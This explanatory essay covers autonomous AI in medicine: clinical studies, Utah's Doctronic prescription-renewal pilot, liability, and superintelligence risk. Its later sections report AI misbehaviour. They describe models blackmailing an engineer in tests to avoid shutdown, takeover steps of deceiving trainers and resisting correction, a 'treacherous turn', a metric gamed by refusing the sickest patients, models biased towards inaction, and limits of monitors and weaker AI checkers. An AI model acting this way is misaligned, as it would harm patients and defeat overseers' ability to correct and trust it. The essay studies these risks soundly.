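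Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote a reply, which Wachter published in full. They call the Oxford work "just a bad study" because the participants were describing someone else's illness. In one scenario, the patient had the worst headache of their life, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, but a participant told the chatbot only about a "bad headache". They argue that a person who really had that headache would have said it was the worst of their life.

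This is a fair criticism of the headache example, but a real patient may know exactly how bad the headache is and still not think to mention that it came on within seconds. A good doctor would ask about that. The chatbots in the Oxford study were general-purpose models from 2024, and they mostly answered what people typed instead of taking a systematic history.

A study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits to an online clinic gives Emanuel and Baker-Butler better evidence. An AI questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who could see the recommendation then spoke to the patient and chose the treatment. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendation optimal in 77% of visits and the doctor's decision optimal in 67%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful.

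Those patients had common complaints, such as urinary and respiratory infections, and the study included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. It is also unclear how many doctors read the AI's advice, so the study does not show that they overrode it. Still, the study weakens Wachter's objection considerably. The two studies are compatible if the important difference is who asks the questions. The Oxford results are a good reason not to offer the public an ordinary chatbot as a doctor, but they are much weaker evidence against a system designed to interview patients.

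### Polish colonoscopies

The claim that doctors are losing skill rests mostly on one study. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

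The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 19 doctors were all very experienced. But nobody randomly assigned them to use AI, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. The study also covered only one visual skill over a few months, so it does not show that doctors who use AI to diagnose rare diseases will forget how to diagnose them.

Emanuel and his co-authors reasonably expect deskilling to widen AI's lead over doctors. Doctors who have lost skill are also worse at catching the AI's mistakes. But autonomous care would presumably erode the same skills faster, since doctors would get no practice. A hospital would then have nobody to take over if the system failed or handled a certain kind of patient badly.

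### What doctors do besides diagnosis

Wachter's main argument is that the JAMA article neglects what doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment, which he thinks patients will continue to value even as AI improves. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only later that he also called taxis, recognised guests and kept strangers out. Wachter admits that reasonable people can disagree about how large this additional contribution from doctors is and how long it will last.

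The same month, the American Medical Association (AMA) published its own list of such contributions in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It names five lasting responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology and training future doctors. The AMA accepts that doctors will give up some of their present tasks. It says patients will rely on doctors for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide, but offers no evidence for that. Researchers could test for synthesis and discernment, and an AI might turn out to have them.

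John Whyte, who runs the AMA, is blunter in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), where he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their answer might change if they learned that the model missed fewer heart attacks. He also argues that practicing medicine involves more than performing diagnostic tests. Emanuel and his co-authors could agree with that and still want AI to do the testing on its own.

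The argument from accountability does not depend on whether doctors are more able than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by Andrew Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a doctor must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result. A patient with early cancer, for example, might reasonably choose surgery, radiation or waiting, depending on which risks she would rather run. The argument is a stronger reason to keep a person involved in hard choices like this than to have a doctor approve every routine prescription.

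Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors, unlike doormen, make mistakes that kill people. They cite an estimate that American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home had prescriptions for drugs that are inappropriate for their age under medical guidelines. They argue that if keeping doctors in charge leads to more deaths, the benefit of human involvement would have to justify those deaths.

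This is the right comparison, but their figures show only how often doctors make mistakes. Researchers would also have to measure how many of those 12 million cases an autonomous AI would get right, how many new mistakes it would make, and what patients would lose. For instance, if patients were less likely to take medicines that an AI had prescribed, their health could be worse even if its prescriptions were more accurate.

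The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Wachter and Emanuel have since joined Alon Bergman in proposing that governments license autonomous clinical AI, much as they license doctors.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than any other US state in practice. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled it did not plan to intervene. In January 2026 the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions.

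Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works alone and refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it. It cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

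Doctronic's founders argue that many people stop taking medicines because renewing them is difficult, and that some die as a result. About three months into the service, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of it would come later. Independent testers who tried to trick the system had found some weaknesses.

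Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every request:

| What the AI recommended | Share of requests | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | 91% approved by the first doctor, 97% by the first or second |
| Do not renew without a clinician | 28% | 69% appropriate, 31% too cautious |

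Doctronic has publicised the 97%, but it calculated the figure generously. A second doctor looked at a renewal only if the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and queried 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83%. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each request on the information the AI had collected.

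Later figures are less impressive. Nonalgorithmic reports that from January to September the service received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both doctors disagreed with the AI. That is about 2% if the reviewers checked 600 renewals, and more if they checked fewer. Doctronic says it knows of no adverse events, but even if it had followed 600 patients and none had come to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200.

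The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the programme stopped, and complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state's licensing division and its AI office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026) noted in reply that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The programme continued, and the AI office and the board set up a joint working group.

The most serious criticism is that the AI may lack the medical information it needs to renew prescriptions safely. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests to check that the dose is still safe. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial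 Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record, and compared the service with the limited information doctors often have when they renew prescriptions. That is a fair standard for patients without a regular doctor, but patients who have one could lose a check that used to happen at the same time as the renewal.

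Utah's results cannot confirm the JAMA argument, because renewing a prescription is much easier than choosing one. But the state is extending the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Legion, Nolla and August AI have further pilots, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, are involved.

### Federal rules and state licences

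At the end of September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Patients who get a second opinion still have their first doctor. Landi (2026) reports that doctors pushed back on Kennedy's claim, in the same week that the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care.

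Federal rules have moved more slowly than his remarks. In August the FDA had published a discussion paper that considered assessing medical devices based on generative AI much as doctors are assessed. In mid-November, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) wrote in *Docs' AI angst* that the agency was weighing whether it needed a new framework. The FDA also regulates only software that counts as a medical device. Money is another obstacle because, according to epocrates, the US payment system has no category for care without a clinician.

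The states may act first. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group that the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up. Under the bill, a state would license a company to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI with no human supervision of each case. The company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state took longer than 90 days to decide on the provisional licence, the company would receive it automatically on its own sworn statement. The AI could then treat patients before anyone outside the company had checked its evidence. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither state passed one.

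In October the AMA published a framework that also uses the word "licensure", but only for permission to perform a defined clinical function. A system might, for example, be allowed only to renew blood-pressure medicines. This fits the evidence better than a general licence does, because success at one medical task is weak evidence of success at a very different one. Some doctors want stricter limits. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) called for model laws against using AI in place of a doctor to prescribe, and against giving AI "providers" independent licences.

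### Who is liable when no clinician signs

If a doctor harms a patient by renewing a prescription, the patient can usually sue for malpractice. The patient has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor and caused the harm. The doctor is an identifiable person with an insurer and a licence that a board can take away.

If no clinician approves a prescription renewal, the company that runs the AI is the obvious party to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for operating and monitoring its system. It leaves patients' legal remedies intact and requires the company to cover any losses its work causes the state agencies. But the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against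 Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

Doctronic's terms of service make a lawsuit harder. Nonalgorithmic reports that in them the company denies that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, limits damages and requires each patient to go to private arbitration alone. Without that relationship, it is less clear that anyone owed the patient a doctor's duty of care. The company does carry malpractice insurance, and a court might refuse to enforce some of the terms. Under the Cicero bill, a provider–patient relationship would exist when a patient relies on the service, which would settle the question of duty in the patient's favour. But the bill would also cap some damages for companies in a state's trial programme and protect the doctor each company names as medical director from automatic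 liability for what the AI does.

Bettelheim and Owens describe an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death in which the maker of a heart-screening program was not liable because its licence agreement left final decisions to doctors. The maker of an autonomous system could hardly use that defence. Removing the doctor may make the company easier to hold liable, which gives companies a reason to keep a doctor involved even if the doctor does not make the AI more accurate.

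Having a doctor approve an AI's decisions would be a bad arrangement for the doctor. Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, described the problem to Wachter, as he recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). In her scenario, an AI is right 20 times in a row and the doctor learns to trust it, then it makes a serious mistake and the patient sues the doctor. In November the AMA asked for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended. It wanted the cost to fall on developers and on hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA is asking for doctors to remain in charge and to be less liable. Those demands are consistent when a doctor has no way to check what the AI did, but it is then unclear what purpose her approval serves.

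A patient who sues the company may also have trouble proving that it did anything wrong. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in 1% of renewals and doctors make one in 2%. The company could argue that its product is safer than a doctor, even if any competent doctor would have avoided the error that harmed her. A court might reject her claim if it compared error rates but accept it if it looked only at her case. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by making the company pay for every harmful error, whether or not it was at fault. Some countries already compensate people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault. If the AI did make half as many errors, the company would pay for fewer errors than doctors would under the same rule.

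## 2025 to 2026: the consequences expected if AI surpasses people in every field

A system that renews prescriptions could be safer than any doctor at that one task without being a superintelligence. Doctors, ethicists and lawyers have also tried to predict what would happen if an AI surpassed people in every field. No such AI exists, so their evidence comes from weaker systems, some of which have gone wrong in ways similar to those they predict.

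### Four scenarios for public health

In 2023 Koebe, Schillings and Schwarz published a scenario analysis of superintelligence and population health. They used a method from corporate planning, which takes two important uncertainties and describes a future for each combination of outcomes. The uncertainties they chose were whether the superintelligence dominates people and whether it improves or damages their health. The brackets in the table contain their present-day analogy for each future.

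| | Health improves | Health gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence dominates | It monitors everyone and steers them towards healthy habits (China's social credit system) | It maximises profits whatever the harm to health (Facebook) |
| People dominate | People use it to improve their own health (Silicon Valley's hopes for the "singularity") | Governments and others use it to manipulate people (disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines) |

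Health can improve or worsen in both rows, so keeping people in charge would not be enough to protect it. The left and right columns differ mainly in whose interests the system serves. Even the better outcomes have drawbacks. Under constant monitoring, people would live longer but lose much of their privacy and freedom to choose. If people stayed in charge, they would need to understand a good deal about health, and privileged groups might get the best technology first.

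The analysis cannot show which future is likely. Koebe and his co-authors collected no new data and expected none of the four scenarios to occur in its pure form. Because the effect on health is one of the two uncertainties, better health in the left column is an assumption, not a finding. The Facebook scenario also fits awkwardly in the top row. If a superintelligence maximises a company's profits on the company's instructions, the company is arguably the one that dominates.

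They recommend writing rules for algorithms into national constitutions and making it easier to sue companies whose algorithms damage health. The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to prevent harm, but only if patients could show that the algorithm had caused it.

### When a machine ranks treatments by its own values

A machine could also limit one patient's freedom without monitoring anyone. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

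1. The designers decide what counts as a benefit, such as longer survival.
2. The program ranks the treatments by that measure.
3. The doctor shows the patient the ranking. Her own values come in only now, as a reaction to a list that somebody else's values have already put in order.
4. The ranking looks like a medical finding, so if she prefers the third treatment she seems to be rejecting the right answer.

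McDougall fears that medicine, which has largely given up the idea that the doctor knows best, will drift into assuming that the computer knows best. This could happen without anyone forcing patients to do anything.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient has three options:

| Treatment | Expected survival | Months of feeling well | Months of feeling ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chemotherapy | 20 months | 6 | 14 |
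| Milder chemotherapy | 16 months | 11 | 5 |
| Comfort care only | 10 months | 9 | 1 |

A program that ranks treatments by survival puts strong chemotherapy first, even for a patient who would put it last because she cares only about the months in which she feels well.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that a program could take the patient's values into account, and probably do so better than an overworked oncologist. In the example, the program would need only the value she places on a month of illness relative to a month of feeling well. If a month of feeling well is worth 1 to her and a month of illness is worth w, strong chemotherapy is worth 6 + 14w and the milder kind 11 + 5w. The strong treatment is better for her only if w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. McDougall also wanted "value-flexible" AI of this kind, so the two disagree more about how dangerous the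 existing program was than about what to build.

Di Nucci also argued that Watson only gave advice and left the decision to the doctor and patient. Autonomous AI care weakens that defence, although even an autonomous system could leave the final choice to the patient. He ended with the worry that mixing the patient's values into the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A program could avoid much of this by showing the patient the months for each treatment before ranking the treatments.

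The problem looks fixable in present-day software. A superintelligence might be harder to fix because it could know the patient's values and still give them little weight. *If Machines Exceed Us*, an article in NEJM AI, raises the concern that such systems may form ethical frameworks unlike ours. For example, a machine might give future patients as much weight as the current one, and recommend the treatment from which doctors would learn most even if another better suited the current patient's goals.

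This is a forecast, and some evidence points against it. Language models learn from human writing, which makes a wholly alien ethics less likely. But training has already given some of them habits that most people do not share, such as a strong bias towards doing nothing.

### Safeguards when no clinician can check the answer

A system can also harm patients when its designers meant well but measured the wrong thing. Ueda and colleagues imagine a hospital that tells a superintelligence to reduce deaths in intensive care, and the system responds by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose 100 patients need intensive care. Of the 20 sickest, 60% would die there, and of the other 80, 10% would, for a total of 20 deaths. If the system turns away the 20 sickest, the unit's death rate falls from 20% to 10%. But if 80% of those 20 then die elsewhere, total deaths among the 100 patients rise from 20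 to 24.

Something similar has already happened with a much simpler program. A widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Using direct measures of illness instead greatly reduced the bias. Researchers could find the mistake because they could look up how ill the patients were.

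Ueda and colleagues review many ways to keep a medical superintelligence aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals and respects the limits that people intend. They also ask how anyone could verify reasoning that people cannot follow, which is a good test of their own proposals.

Several of these proposals depend on clinicians recognising a good answer. In one, the system would train on simulated cases while experienced doctors rated its treatment plans. If the doctors could not tell which plan was best, they would reward the most convincing one. Second opinions and team meetings have the same weakness. The system could also explain its decisions at several levels of detail, for specialists and for patients, but a doctor might understand a simplified explanation without knowing whether it was the real reason.

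Fixed limits should hold up better. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program will never do a certain thing, such as exceed the maximum dose of a drug. Checking such a limit doesn't require knowing the best treatment. Ueda and colleagues also hope to rule out actions that increase "predicted patient harm", but that proof would be only as reliable as the prediction.

Researchers can also look for bias without knowing the right answer. In one experiment described in the review, they gave nine language models the same clinical cases and changed only details such as the patient's income or sexuality. The models recommended expensive scans more often for patients with high incomes. Income is not a medical reason for a scan, even if it may be unclear who needed one. This kind of test would work on a superintelligence too, as long as people agreed on which details should not matter.

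Another proposal is to have several weaker AI systems check different parts of a stronger one's decision. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three checkers each examine the whole decision and each catches 80% of dangerous recommendations, then out of 1,000 dangerous recommendations, 8 get past all three when their mistakes are unrelated and 200 when they all miss the same ones. Systems that learned from similar data could well make the same mistakes.

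Ueda and colleagues suggest a hospital committee that monitors the system's results and can suspend it. The committee could count deaths without understanding any of the system's decisions, but the count would have to include patients the system had turned away. Monitoring would have to continue indefinitely, because a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one regulators approved. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires human oversight of high-risk medical AI, but a person who cannot judge the system's advice can do little more than watch for bad results or switch the system off.

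All of these checks rely on good behaviour so far being evidence of good behaviour later. Ueda and colleagues warn of a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. A proven dose limit might still hold in that case, if the system could not get round the software enforcing it, but a record of good test results would not help much.

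### From a health goal to loss of control

In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues (2023) called for a moratorium on self-improving AGI. Most of their article concerns narrower AI. According to BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, they warned of political manipulation and surveillance, cheap autonomous weapons and mass unemployment, none of which requires superintelligence. They considered the threat from self-improving AGI all-encompassing because people might connect such a system to vehicles, weapons and the digital systems that run society.

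Richard Armitage, a British GP, describes the route to catastrophe in more detail. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, sets out these steps:

1. Someone builds an AGI, which improves itself until it is a superintelligence.
2. It pursues a desirable goal in a terrible way. To reduce deaths in childbirth it might sterilise people by force, and to stop infections it might quarantine everyone.
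3. It takes up other aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining power, avoiding shutdown, controlling energy grids and deceiving the people who train it.
4. Once it is autonomous enough, people can no longer correct it. It might then kill them deliberately, take the resources they need or destroy them as a side effect.

If intelligence and goals are as independent as Bostrom thought, the machine in the sterilisation example would not have to be stupid. A superintelligence could know, as any doctor would, that people did not want this, and still not share their wishes.

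In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, which is small-scale evidence for part of the third step. The fourth step has no comparable evidence and relies on the argument that a much more capable system would both want to resist correction and succeed.

Armitage became slightly more cautious during 2025. In May he wrote that a superintelligence would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch. A longer version from September, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), omits that sentence and lists resistance to shutdown among the risks. The later wording fits the evidence better. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of several possible causes, similarly describes a misaligned system that "might" treat human oversight as an obstacle and destroy people through indifference.

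Sceptics doubt both the explosion and the emphasis on intelligence. *Trust and Cooperation* points out that writers who compare AI with an exponential curve give less attention to how limited resources slow growth, or to how small uncertainties make some systems unpredictable. It argues that the real danger is power, because an AI much less intelligent than a person could destroy humanity if someone put it in control of nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to be careful with existing AI, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might obtain power that nobody meant to give it, for instance by persuading or deceiving people.

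Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from those harms. The experiments measured only public concern, though, and a government or research funder with a limited budget might still have to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing immediate harms.

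### Doctors, legal persons and unequal access

Armitage wants doctors to campaign on AI as they did on nuclear weapons. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for explaining what a nuclear war would do to people's health. Doctors have public trust and international networks, but they know far less about controlling an AI than about the injuries nuclear weapons cause, so they would need AI researchers to tell them which risks were realistic.

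The role of hospital doctors is less clear. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI does more of the reasoning, doctors' distinctive skill will be governing how medicine uses it. They think doctors must keep asking what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person and what the general evidence means in this particular case. In their view, real oversight requires a doctor who can reach an independent judgement, not merely one who is present.

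The proposal makes sense for present-day AI, though nobody has tested whether doctors can do this reliably. It is harder to apply to a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than any doctor at judging what is true and how the evidence applies. Doctors could still take responsibility for what happens and help patients decide what they want. Those roles depend on whom the patient trusts and whom society holds responsible, so a more accurate machine would not automatically take them over.

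If AI provided care without a doctor, courts might have to decide whether the AI itself could be held responsible. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as a company. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes two reasons for giving AI this status, practical convenience and moral worth. He thinks most countries could do so, but none has to and all should refrain for now. If a medical AI were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured patient to sue the AI, which might own nothing. Care without a doctor might make it easier for patients to hold a company liable, which is one of the few legal advantages it might offer them, and making the AI a legal person would remove that advantage.

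Chesterman expects a superintelligence to raise a deeper problem, because licences, fines and lawsuits work only if the state can force someone to obey. He sets out four options:

- States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions.
- They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could let AI act on behalf of people in limited areas, such as trading, with people remaining liable.
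- They could agree on international standards that change as AI does.

He does not rule out granting a machine legal personality later if it showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. Being better at diagnosis would not be evidence of any of these, and he sees no sign that current systems are conscious.

Even an otherwise harmless superintelligence could make access to health care less equal. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) point out that insurance works partly because insurers cannot predict exactly who will become ill. Suppose 10 out of 100 people will need $50,000 of care each in a year and the other 90 will need $2,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone about $6,800 to cover its costs. If an AI could identify the 10, and the law did not require insurers to ignore its prediction, the insurer could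 charge the other 90 people $2,000 each, and the 10 who most needed insurance would have to pay $50,000 each.

Sparrow and Hatherley also doubt that doctors would spend the time AI saved them with their patients, because demand for health care is almost unlimited and hospitals can measure the number of patients treated more easily than the kindness shown to them. In the long run, AI might take patients' jobs as well as doctors'. McCoy and colleagues note that unemployment is strongly associated with poor health. That evidence comes from societies where most people work and losing a job often means losing income and status, so it may not apply if machines did nearly all the work and everyone shared the proceeds. McCoy and colleagues doubt that such sharing would happen by itself, because automation has so far tended to shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

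### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. The institute's website has since listed 134,015.

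The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the pope on AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The range of signatories is good evidence that the concern is widespread, but most of them have no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

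The sentence that calls for the ban does not define superintelligence, and the texts around it describe it differently. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026) writes "most cognitive tasks" in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Only the second wording would cover an AI that surpassed everyone at 60 tasks out of 100. Neither covers a program that only diagnoses patients, and the press release explicitly supports controllable AI for health.

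The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), a commentary by one signatory, says the risk of everyone dying should be very low but need not be zero, and gives no figure. Scientists might struggle to reach a consensus without a superintelligence to test, since a superintelligence might not behave as well as a weaker system did.

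The institute released the statement alongside a poll of Americans, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, some of whom may have had no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of support for something like the ban.

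Chesterman argues that bans alone seldom stop a technology from spreading, that developers might move abroad or work in secret, and that lawmakers would struggle to define the threshold for a prohibition. He acknowledges, however, that countries have agreed to prohibit biological and chemical weapons. Russell denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction.

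### The United States and China in November 2026

A prohibition would be hard to enforce without the two countries that lead in AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), neither government put that agreement in writing after the talks.

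In the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay from the Chinese Communist Party's journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A demand to keep AI under human control is weaker than the October statement's demand, because a government could accept it and still race to build a superintelligence it believed it could control.
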